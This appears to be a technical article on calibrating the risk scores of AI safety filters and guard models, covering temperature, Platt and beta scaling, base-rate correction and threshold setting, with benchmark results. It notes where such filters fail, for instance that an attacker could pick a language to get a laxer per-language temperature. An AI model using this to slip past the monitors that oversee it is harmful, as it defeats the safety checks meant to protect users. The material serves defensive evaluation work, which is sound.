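On one set of jailbreak prompts in the paper, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had an ECE of 34.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) and recall. Liu and colleagues take this as a warning that a guard model can classify well and still give unreliable confidence scores.

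The warning is sound, but overconfidence cannot be the main cause here. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts are wrong. A bin's confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its error rate, so overconfidence explains at most about 13 of the 34.9 points of ECE. If Liu and colleagues computed ECE by the formula they give, the other 21 or more points come from bins in which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. A temperature above 1 would make this underconfidence worse.

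They then tried three corrections that leave the guard model itself unchanged. The first was temperature scaling. The other two, contextual calibration and batch calibration, correct a model's lean towards one label, which they estimate from a blank input or from a batch of unlabelled inputs. Averaged over the models, ECE changed as follows:

| | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
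|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: mean ECE | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| Prompts: models improved | – | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Responses: mean ECE | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Responses: models improved | – | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling works better for responses. On prompts, contextual calibration helped more models than temperature scaling did, but it raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%, which cancels the other five models' gains in the average.

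Temperature scaling looks weak here partly because each model's temperature was fitted on XSTest and then used on every other dataset, since most of the datasets have no separate calibration set. On XSTest itself, the mean ECE of the six prompt models fell from 15.6% to 11.1%. On the other six prompt datasets, it was 22.0% before scaling and 22.1% after. The small gain on prompts in the table therefore comes entirely from XSTest.

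### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave temperature scaling a fairer test, though mostly on a different kind of filter. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and asks every model whether to flag each item. The main subjects are six open general-purpose language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. They answer with one of two letters, and the relative probability of the two letters gives the risk score.

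Two of the six models make opposite kinds of errors. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of the benign items and misses 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flags 10% of the benign items and misses 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo has one of the two lowest ECEs, 12.7%, against 36.8% for Llama. An operator who chose a filter by ECE could easily end up with the one that misses the most harmful items. Biswas cites a related objection, that an overall ECE does not show where in the score range the errors lie.

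Llama's calibration error is 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, while OLMo's is 31% on harmful items and 6% on benign ones. These errors also depend partly on the wording of the task. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, and the direction of Gemma's and OLMo's errors reversed on some datasets.

All six models were overconfident. Their average confidence was 94%, but they were right only 74% of the time. For each model, Hu fitted one temperature on a random half of the pooled items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 different splits:

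| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 6.0 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 5.0 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 4.1 times |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 3.5 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 3.2 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 2.8 times |

These temperatures are high. At T = 9, a raw score of 0.999 becomes 0.68. The best three models had little miscalibration left to correct, since even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 2% to 3% on a test set of 700 items.

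Temperature scaling cannot change a predicted label, so Llama still flags 85% of the benign items. It is right on only 54% of all items, so its average confidence must fall to about 54% for it to be calibrated. Most of its corrected scores must therefore be close to 0.5. Such scores reflect how often Llama is right, but they give an operator almost no help in deciding which items to block or review.

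Hu also ran four dedicated guard models on six of the seven datasets, leaving out one about everyday moral judgments:

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Aegis-Guard 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |

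All four guards have a lower ECE and raise fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but two of them miss far more harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are items it was never meant to catch. WildGuard and Aegis-Guard had an advantage because their training data overlap with the datasets of the same names. Without the results affected by this overlap, the guards' average ECE is about 13%. Hu reports temperatures only for the general-purpose models, so the large reductions in the earlier table are not direct evidence about dedicated guards.

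### Other measurements

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models on seven datasets without scaling. Average ECE ranged from 8.8% for their own model, LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8% for the smaller of two Granite Guardian models. Llama Guard 3 had the second-lowest average, 9.5%. One of the datasets contains only harmless prompts, which favours filters that give low scores to nearly everything.

ECE depended at least as much on the dataset as on the model, so a single ECE for a guard model means little without the name of the dataset. All 13 models had an ECE between 1.9% and 8.1% on a set of responses to XSTest prompts, but between 10.5% and 42.4% on BeaverTails, a broader collection of prompts and responses.

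Published calibration errors can differ even for the same filter on the same dataset. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7% and 8.0%. Lek and colleagues also report lower figures for both models on OpenAI's moderation dataset and on XSTest. Differences in prompt templates, preprocessing or binning may explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause. It is therefore safer to compare filters using figures from the same paper.

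Lek and colleagues also report Brier scores and log loss, and Llama Guard 4's results show why ECE alone is not enough. Its ECE is 12.7%, nearly the same as NemoGuard's 12.6%, and its Brier score is only slightly worse, but its log loss is 1.69, against 0.50 for NemoGuard. Scoring every input 0.5 would give a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 must therefore make some of its mistakes with extreme confidence, which has little effect on ECE.

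*Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of how guard models react to paraphrases, finds that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma tend to be overconfident and that temperature scaling lowers their ECE. Training the models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text improved calibration about as much. Unlike temperature scaling at a cut-off of 0.5, that training can also change which inputs the filter flags.

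Small text encoders, the type of network behind many prompt-injection detectors, may be better calibrated before scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small and fast classifiers, describes encoders of the BERT family as moderately well calibrated without correction. That description applies to text classification in general and may not hold for a safety filter under attack.

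The worst calibration figures come from guard models given unfamiliar kinds of input. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on records of an AI agent's actions and on policies supplied by the user. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these formats. Their own small model, trained on the same safety cases rewritten as prompts, conversations and agent records, had an average ECE 35 points lower on these tests than the guard it started from. The new training barely changed ECE on ordinary prompts and responses, which the original guard was built for.

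### How much does one temperature remove?

The best evidence comes from tests in which the calibration and test inputs have the same source. In Safety-Flag, one temperature removed between 62% and 82% of the ECE. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on three dedicated guards, fitting each temperature on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix and measuring ECE on the test part:

| Model | Task | ECE before | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
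|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A matching calibration set gave lower error than XSTest in all six cases, even with only 100 examples. But it removed 18% to 30% of the error, far less than in Safety-Flag. Some of the difference may come from the procedure. Hu fitted on about 700 items instead of 100. Liu and colleagues also only searched temperatures up to 5, and five of Hu's six models needed a higher one.

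The guards' lopsided errors probably matter more. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2% of the benign ones. Given these rates and the size of the dataset, its "unsafe" verdicts were right about 93% of the time and its "safe" verdicts only about 67%. Only the "safe" verdicts need much lower confidence, but a temperature changes the confidence of logits of −3 and +3 by the same amount. Results in Safety-Flag hint at the same limit, since the two models with the most lopsided errors, Llama and OLMo, also had the smallest percentage reductions in ECE from scaling.

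## When is one temperature not enough?

With two classes, a temperature can stretch or shrink the logits around zero but cannot shift them, so logits of +4 and −4 always end up equally far from zero. That suits a filter whose "attack" and "benign" verdicts are equally reliable, but the error rates of the Llama Guard models show that a real guard's verdicts can be far from equally reliable.

### A lopsided filter

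Suppose a calibration set has 40 inputs. Twenty have a logit of +4, and 16 of those are attacks. The other twenty have a logit of −4, and one of those is an attack. The raw scores are 0.982 and 0.018, while the attack rates are 0.80 and 0.05. The filter is far too confident when it predicts an attack and only slightly too confident when it predicts a benign input.

The two corrected scores add up to 1 at any temperature, but the two attack rates add up to 0.85, so no temperature can make both scores match their attack rates. The temperature with the lowest log loss is 4 / ln 7, or about 2.06, which gives scores of 0.875 and 0.125.

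Platt scaling adds the missing shift. It fits a slope a, which does the work of 1/T, and an intercept c:

q = sigmoid(a·z + c)

To match both attack rates, 4a + c must equal ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and −4a + c must equal ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. Adding the equations gives c = −0.78, and subtracting them gives a = 0.54.

| | Score at logit +4 | Score at logit −4 | Expected attacks | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
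| Raw scores | 0.982 | 0.018 | 20 | 0.52 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.875 | 0.125 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Platt scaling | 0.80 | 0.05 | 17 | 0.35 |

The calibration set contains 17 attacks, so only Platt scaling gives the correct total. Temperature scaling also made the lower score less accurate, moving it from 3 points too low to 7.5 points too high. The confidence version of ECE does not detect this error. After temperature scaling, every verdict has a confidence of 0.875 and 35 of the 40 are right, which makes this ECE zero, whereas the ECE of the risk score is 7.5%.

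Platt scaling keeps the ranking as long as the slope a is positive, so AUROC stays the same. But it can change verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5. In the example, the corrected score reaches 0.5 at a logit of 1.44, so inputs with logits between 0 and 1.44 switch from "attack" to "benign". This does no harm if the operator sets the cut-off after calibrating.

Some software applies the Platt formula to the probability p instead of the logit, as does *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026). No choice of slope and intercept then leaves the scores unchanged, so the fit may worsen the calibration of a filter that was already calibrated. When Berta and colleagues tested both versions, Platt scaling on probabilities worsened results in their largest group of two-class experiments, while Platt scaling on logits was among the three best methods overall.

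### Correcting for a different base rate

An operator can sometimes work out the shift without fitting anything. If the scores are calibrated on a set with one base rate and the traffic has another, the correction is to add the difference in log odds:

logit(new score) = logit(old score) + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an input with a given score is an attack are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often attacks receive that score than benign inputs do. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the mix of attacks and benign inputs, so only the base-rate odds need replacing when that mix changes.

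In the example service, one request in a thousand is an attack. If the filter was calibrated on a set that is half attacks, the formula subtracts 6.91 from every logit. A score of 0.9 then means a probability of just under 1%, as before. A request must score at least 0.9996 on the old scale to have a 70% chance of being an attack.

The formula requires calibrated scores, so calibration has to come first. The lopsided set was 42.5% attacks, so adjusting the scores for the service means subtracting 6.60 from every logit. The calibrated score of 0.80 becomes 0.0054. Without calibration, the raw score of 0.982 would become 0.069, almost 13 times too high.

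The formula also assumes that the inputs within each class look the same in the service as in the calibration set. Calibration sets often violate this assumption because researchers like to include harmless prompts with alarming wording, which are rare in ordinary traffic. If benign requests are ten times less likely to score 0.9 in the service than in the calibration set, the true probability that a request with that score is harmful is about 8%, not the 0.9% the formula gives.

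Finally, the operator needs to know the new base rate. An estimate of twice the true rate doubles the odds for every request. A random sample of 10,000 requests to the example service would contain about ten attacks, but the count could easily be four or sixteen by chance.

### More flexible curves

Platt scaling corrects all logits with a single straight line. Beta calibration bends it by giving low and high scores separate slopes, a and d:

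logit(q) = a·ln(p) − d·ln(1 − p) + c

If a equals d, this is Platt scaling. The correction depends mainly on a near p = 0, where the second term almost vanishes, and on d near p = 1, where the first term does. With a = 0.5, d = 1 and c = 0, a score of 0.01 rises to 0.09 while a score of 0.99 stays at 0.99. A temperature of 2 would also raise 0.01 to 0.09, but it would lower 0.99 to 0.91. A guard such as the first Llama Guard, whose "safe" verdicts were much less reliable than its "unsafe" ones, needs roughly the correction that raises low scores and leaves high ones alone.

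Isotonic regression drops the formula and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The usual algorithm sorts the inputs by score and uses their labels as the starting values. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two and replaces them with their average, and it continues until no value is out of order. Suppose ten inputs, from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1, 1.

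According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores but is more prone to overfitting. In the example, the steps can take any shape, but they reduce ten different scores to four, and no cut-off can separate inputs on the same step. The function also assigns the top three inputs an attack probability of 1 and the bottom two a probability of 0, on almost no evidence. A single later attack on the bottom step would make the log loss infinite.

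Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tried these methods on 21 kinds of classifier, using two-class tasks with tabular data:

| | Average change in log loss | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% |
| Isotonic regression | slight increase | – |

Isotonic regression did lower the Brier score, by 3.7% on average, which suggests that a few certain but wrong scores made its log loss worse. The strongest classifiers seldom improved with any correction. Some of the harm may have come from smaller training sets, since Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration data out of each classifier's training data. An operator who calibrates a ready-made filter doesn't reduce its training data.

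Berta and colleagues found a similar ranking in their 1,159 two-class experiments. Beta calibration, Platt scaling on logits and a related method called quadratic scaling performed best. Standard isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins the steps with sloping lines. Methods that sort scores into bins often scored well on ECE but made the Brier score worse. How much correction helped depended on the models. On older tabular classifiers, even the best method beat only about 60% of its rivals, while uncorrected scores beat about half. On image networks, the best method beat over 80% and uncorrected scores beat under 20%. None of the experiments involved a language model, so applying the results to guard models relies on analogy.

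A shift or a curve may also be unnecessary. On the film reviews that Guo and colleagues used, isotonic regression lowered the ECE only 0.2 points more than temperature scaling did, a difference too small to matter on 1,821 test reviews.

### Filters with many categories

Some filters sort inputs into categories of harm, and each category may have its own bias. Vector scaling gives every category its own multiplier and intercept. Matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones, so it could learn, for example, that a high logit for "violence" usually means the logit for "weapons" is too low. A filter with 14 categories of harm and a "safe" class needs 30 parameters for vector scaling and 240 for matrix scaling.

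Matrix scaling overfits badly when there are many classes. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images to fit its 10,100 parameters for a 110-layer network with 100 classes, and the ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Vector scaling did about as well as a single temperature, and the fitted multipliers were nearly all the same. Vasilev and D'yakonov found that matrix scaling also made the predicted classes less accurate, except on a dataset with only ten classes.

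Performance does not depend only on the number of parameters. Berta and colleagues' best multiclass method has as many parameters as plain matrix scaling, which barely improved on a single temperature. But the best method penalises large parameters, with penalties that depend on the number of classes and the number of calibration inputs. An operator with modest data could fit Platt scaling to each category against all the others. This method ranked fifth and is very fast, but it fell well behind on datasets with many classes.

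### Separate temperatures for languages or types of input

A filter's scores can be calibrated on average but wrong for every group of inputs. Suppose that at a logit of +4, 95% of English inputs are attacks but only 65% of inputs in other languages are, and that at −4 the rates are 5% and 35%. If the groups are equally large, a single temperature gives every input at +4 a score of 0.80, which matches the overall rate. Separate temperatures of 1.36 for English and 6.46 for other languages would give the correct scores of 0.95 and 0.65.

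Unlike a single temperature, separate temperatures for each group can change the ranking of inputs. An English input with a logit of 2 now scores 0.81 and outranks an input in another language with a logit of 4. AUROC can rise because the separate temperatures add information about how reliable the logits are in each group. It can also fall if those temperatures are badly estimated.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that groups differ this much. They split one set of responses to jailbreak prompts by the model that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on responses from Koala. Each group had only about 60 responses, so these figures are rough. A temperature fitted on XSTest lowered the ECEs to 6.7% and 34.6%, which left the gap about as wide as before.

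Each group needs its own labelled attacks, and the system must correctly identify the group each input belongs to. If the groups are languages, an attacker can choose the temperature by choosing which language to write in. If the groups differ mainly in how common attacks are, they need different intercepts, which can be calculated with the base-rate formula.

### Corrections without labelled data

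Contextual calibration and batch calibration appeal to operators of prompted guard models because they need no labels. Both amount to Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1, and they differ only in how they estimate the intercept.

Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability that the guard gave it for a blank input, such as a single space, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In terms of logits:

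logit(q) = logit(p) − logit(score of the blank input)

The method's weak point is its assumption that a blank prompt should score 0.5. A blank prompt is harmless, so a guard should give it a low risk score. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds 5.3 to all its logits, and any prompt with a raw score above 0.005 now scores above 0.5. This explains Liu and colleagues' odd results for WildGuard. On two datasets with only harmful prompts, the method cut its ECE from 4.4% and 6.3% to almost zero, but on ToxicChat, where 87% of the prompts are benign, it raised the ECE from 19.8% to 39.0%.

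Responses follow the same pattern. Five of the nine guards gave a blank response a more than 89% probability of being safe, and contextual calibration raised each one's average ECE by 7 to 22 points. For the other four, the change ranged from a drop of 7 points to a rise of 2. An operator can therefore check the score of a blank input first and distrust contextual calibration if that score is extreme.

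Batch calibration replaces the blank input's score with the average score over a batch of unlabelled inputs. It then shifts the scores so that an input with an average score gets 0.5, which makes sense only if about half the batch are attacks. On the two datasets with only harmful prompts, batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE to 25.2% and 30.6%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the method performed poorly because the shares of safe and unsafe inputs were unequal, and these figures are consistent with that explanation. In the example service, a calibrated filter's scores average 0.001, so batch calibration would add 6.9 to every logit and exactly undo the base-rate correction.

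An operator who knows the base rate can make better use of the same unlabelled traffic by choosing the intercept that makes the average score equal the base rate. But the operator can't tell whether the slope is right without labels.

### Training a filter to give probabilities

All of these methods correct the scores after the filter is trained. The alternative is to train the filter to produce calibrated probabilities from the start.

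Changing the loss function used in training can improve calibration. Focal loss multiplies the log loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the filter gives to the true label. Making the filter more certain of examples it already classifies correctly then reduces the loss very little. In Vasilev and D'yakonov's comparison of image classifiers, one network with 100 classes had a calibration error of 20.9% after ordinary training and 4.5% after training with focal loss at γ = 3.

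Huang and colleagues changed the training labels instead. They trained ProbGuard, the filter that estimates whether an unfinished response will turn out unsafe, on the share of sampled completions that were unsafe, so its labels include values such as 0.25 as well as 0 and 1. They argue that the same opening words can lead to a safe or an unsafe response, and that a guard trained on yes-or-no labels never learns to express this uncertainty. ProbGuard uses the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so it works only where the operator has access to them.

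ProbGuard's ECE averaged 3.7% across nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 13.1% for the best of 13 other methods. Huang and colleagues' claim that ProbGuard was the best calibrated in all nine holds for Brier score but not for ECE, because ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE in one of them (9.4% against 9.9%).

Most of the improvement seems to come from the training targets. When Huang and colleagues trained the same filter on only the tokens the model had chosen, without the probabilities of the alternatives, its ECE on one dataset was 0.6% to 4.1% across the three models, compared with 0.7% to 2.8% when they included the probabilities.

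The comparison doesn't show that training beats a correction after the fact, because Huang and colleagues do not report fitting a temperature or a Platt curve to any of the 13 rivals. Most of those rivals were also built to judge whether a text is unsafe, not whether its continuation will be. The same judge model supplied the targets for both training and testing, so if it has a systematic bias, ProbGuard could learn that bias and still look well calibrated. Unlike any later correction, though, training can improve the ranking as well as the scores.

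Lek and colleagues say their guard is substantially better calibrated than its rivals, and they also credit its training for this. But its average ECE was less than one percentage point lower than that of Llama Guard 3, which had no special training for calibration.

### Choosing by the number of labelled attacks

Attacks are usually scarcer than benign inputs, so the number of labelled attacks limits what an operator can fit. In the lopsided example, 17 of the 40 inputs are attacks. The fitted intercept of −0.78 has a standard error of about 0.58, and if no shift were needed, chance would produce an improvement in fit at least as large about one time in seven. Platt scaling matches the 40 inputs perfectly, but they are too few to show that a temperature would do worse on new ones. The standard error would be about 0.34 with 50 attacks and 0.17 with 200.

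Isotonic regression needs far more inputs because it estimates each step separately. Estimating an attack rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 inputs on that step, so even five steps need more than a thousand.

These figures suggest the following rule, for an operator with at least as many benign inputs as attacks:

| Labelled attacks | Method |
|---|---|
| None | Match the average score to an estimated base rate |
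| Fewer than 50 | Temperature scaling |
| 50 to 300 | Platt scaling on logits |
| 300 to 1,000 | Beta calibration, or separate temperatures for groups with at least 50 attacks each |
| More than 1,000 | Isotonic regression as well, preferably with smoothed steps |

The boundaries are rules of thumb based on this arithmetic, not on tests of safety filters. An operator near a boundary can fit both methods and keep the simpler one unless the other has a clearly lower log loss on held-out data. ECE is a poor basis for this choice because it favours methods whose output is a step function. If the share of attacks in the calibration set differs from the share in the traffic, the base-rate correction comes last in every row.

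The count should also include only attacks that really differ from each other. Five hundred copies of one jailbreak template with the names changed will get nearly the same logit, so they provide little more information for calibration than a single copy.

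## Where should the line between allowing and blocking go?

An operator who uses a single threshold can choose it by weighing the harm of blocking safe content against the harm of allowing unsafe content, which requires calibrated scores. The operator can instead choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a set limit, even if the scores aren't calibrated.

### Choosing by cost

Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a benign input and C_FN the cost of letting an attack through. If an input has probability p of being an attack, blocking it costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average and allowing it costs p·C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

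p·C_FN > (1 − p)·C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 |

The formula can also be used to find the trade-off a threshold implies. With calibrated scores, an operator who blocks only above 0.7 treats a false alarm as 2.3 times as bad as a miss, which few operators of a safety filter would say they intended.

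A threshold of 0.0099 is less extreme than it looks, because only one request in a thousand in the example service is an attack. A request with that score is therefore ten times as likely as the average request to be an attack. If the scores were calibrated to a test set that is half attacks, the same request would score 0.91.

This rule works only if the scores are calibrated. For the overconfident filter whose fitted temperature was 2.89, a raw score of 0.0099 corresponds to a calibrated probability of 17%. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.0099 without scaling the scores will let through requests with up to a 17% chance of being attacks. The operator wanted to treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm but is treating it as only five times as bad.

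A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not rule this out. If 3% of requests that score 0.008 are attacks, the gap is about 2 percentage points, which would be excellent for a guard model, but the filter allows all of those requests when it should block them. Checking the scores in that region takes a lot of data, because 1,000 requests with a true attack probability of 1% could easily include anywhere from four to seventeen attacks.

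The values of C_FN and C_FP are usually guesses. A missed attack does harm only if the model behind the filter complies, so C_FN should be the harm of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that a missed one succeeds. If the model refuses nine out of ten attacks that get past the filter, a C_FN-to-C_FP ratio of 100 falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 0.091.

### Choosing by a false-alarm budget

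An operator who can't put a price on a miss may still know how many false alarms users will tolerate. The budget rule fixes a false-positive rate α and sets the threshold τ at the matching quantile of the scores of benign inputs:

τ = Q_(1−α)(benign scores)

With 10,000 benign inputs and a budget of 1%, τ is the 101st highest score, so that exactly 100 inputs score above it if there are no ties. Tehabsim and colleagues use a budget of 5% to compare detectors with earlier work and 1% as the stricter standard for deployment. The rule sets the threshold without labelled attacks, but some are needed to measure how many attacks the filter then misses.

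If the operator sets the threshold to block a fixed share of benign inputs, temperature scaling doesn't change which inputs the filter blocks, because it preserves their ranking. For example, if 1% of benign logits exceed τ, dividing every logit by T moves the threshold to τ/T, and the same inputs exceed it.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on phishing and spam emails in *ConformalGuard*. This task differs from catching attacks on language models but uses the same kind of threshold. They scored about 8,000 test emails with a fine-tuned BERT classifier and two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. For all three models, recall and the false-positive rate were the same to three decimals with and without temperature scaling.

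They attribute this to coarse scores, since Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. But BERT produced 1,176 different values and its results did not change either, as expected from the argument about ranking. Coarse scores cause a separate problem because they only let the false-positive rate move in jumps. The threshold meant to give Claude a 1% rate gave 4% on the test emails. Chance can't explain such a large overshoot, given that 1,705 legitimate emails were used to set the threshold. More likely, the 1% point fell inside a large group of emails with the same score, so the filter flagged the whole group.

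### When calibration still matters

The budget rule cannot help an operator whose policy already sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, for example 100 times as bad. To turn that ratio into a threshold, the operator needs scores that can be read as probabilities.

Calibration also matters when several filters share a limit on false alarms. Suppose one filter checks users' prompts, another checks retrieved documents, and the operator will accept 1,000 false alarms a day in total. Giving both filters the same false-positive rate would probably catch fewer attacks than the limit allows. Suppose a prompt right at its threshold has a 5% chance of being an attack, and a document at its threshold has a 0.5% chance. If the operator blocks 100 more borderline prompts and lets through 100 more borderline documents, the filters catch four or five more attacks. False alarms also fall slightly,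 because the prompts add about 95 and the documents remove about 99.5. Such exchanges stop helping only when both thresholds correspond to the same probability of an attack, and the operator can find that point only if both filters' scores are calibrated.

If a wave of attacks raises the base rate in the example service from 0.1% to 1%, a budget threshold stays where it is and still flags the same share of benign requests. With a cost threshold, the filter can flag more requests, because correcting for the new base rate multiplies the odds for every request by about ten. A request that used to score 0.0015 now scores 0.015 and crosses the threshold of 0.0099. This adjustment is right only if the scores were calibrated before the correction.

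### Precision at low base rates

The precision of a filter's blocks depends on its recall, its false-positive rate (FPR) and the base rate π:

precision = recall·π / (recall·π + FPR·(1 − π))

For the example filter, with 90 attacks among 1,089 flags, it is about 8%. The alternatives below show what would improve it:

| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example filter | 90 | 999 | 8% |
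| Miss rate of 0 instead of 10% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| FPR of 0.1% instead of 1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Base rate of 1% instead of 0.1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

Catching every attack barely raises precision, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises it almost sixfold. Operators of filters on mostly benign traffic therefore care about false-positive rates far below 1%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, worked out the same effect for real filters. They fine-tuned two small text encoders, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, on about 27,000 prompts. Both reached an F1 above 98% on held-out prompts, of which roughly half were injections. From their error rates, precision at lower base rates would be:

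| Benign inputs per injection | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89% | 81% |
| 99 | 43% | 28% |
| 999 | 7% | 4% |

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm. The example filter stops one attack for every 11.1 false alarms, so if a miss does less harm than 11 false alarms, the service would be better off with no filter than with this one at this threshold. If a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the filter cuts the daily harm from the equivalent of 10,000 false alarms to 1,999.

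A filter can have high enough precision even if its threshold is in the wrong place, because precision averages over everything the filter blocks. Nearly all the attacks it catches may have very high scores. If only 0.2% of the requests just above the threshold are attacks, the filter should let those requests through at a cost ratio of 100, even if 8% of all the requests it blocks are attacks.

### How many benign inputs a small budget needs

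A filter that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign inputs is (1 − r)^n, which is about 5% when r = 0.1% and n = 3,000. A clean run of 3,000 inputs therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.1%, and a rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 false alarms a day in the example service. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

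Measuring a false-positive rate takes more inputs than bounding it. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, requires a sample with about 100 false alarms.

| Budget | Inputs without a false alarm to rule out a higher rate | Inputs to measure the rate to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

Published evaluations often have far too few benign prompts to measure a low false-positive rate reliably. Akinrele and Gowda report how many attacks each detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the test set drawn from the same sources as their training data has only 40 benign prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%. At the nominal 1% rate, their DeBERTa classifier caught 74% of attacks and their RoBERTa classifier 55%, averaged over three random splits, but the result in each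 split depends on the scores of one or two benign prompts. Their other test sets have between 339 and 1,993 benign prompts, so a 1% rate allows between 3 and 19 false alarms.

Ordinary traffic is an easy source of benign inputs, but it also contains attacks, which can distort the threshold when the false-positive budget is small. Suppose the operator of the example service treats a day's 100,000 unlabelled requests as benign. With a budget of 1%, at most 100 of the 1,000 highest-scoring requests are attacks, so the true false-positive rate is at least 0.9%. With a budget of 0.1%, the 100 highest-scoring requests could all be attacks. The threshold would then be so high that the filter flags almost no benign requests but misses many attacks it could have caught with few additional false positives. Someone has to review the highest-scoring requests and remove the attacks before the operator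 uses the data to set the threshold.

Even with a large sample, a threshold can miss its target false-positive rate if the sample differs from the prompts real users send. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training language models. They tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts. Its false-positive rate on real users' prompts was 12% to 27%, depending on the model. Chance in a sample of 200 would explain a difference of only about three percentage points from the 5% target.

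### Why 0.5 and maximum F1 are poor defaults

Many filters ship with a threshold of 0.5. With calibrated scores, that is the right choice only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If the scores were calibrated on a balanced test set, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only 0.1% in the example service, so blocking at that score treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. In both cases, keeping the default sets a ratio that nobody chose. Temperature scaling does not fix this, because it doesn't change which scores fall above 0.5.

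Another common practice is to choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a validation set. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × (attacks caught) / (inputs flagged + attacks in the set)

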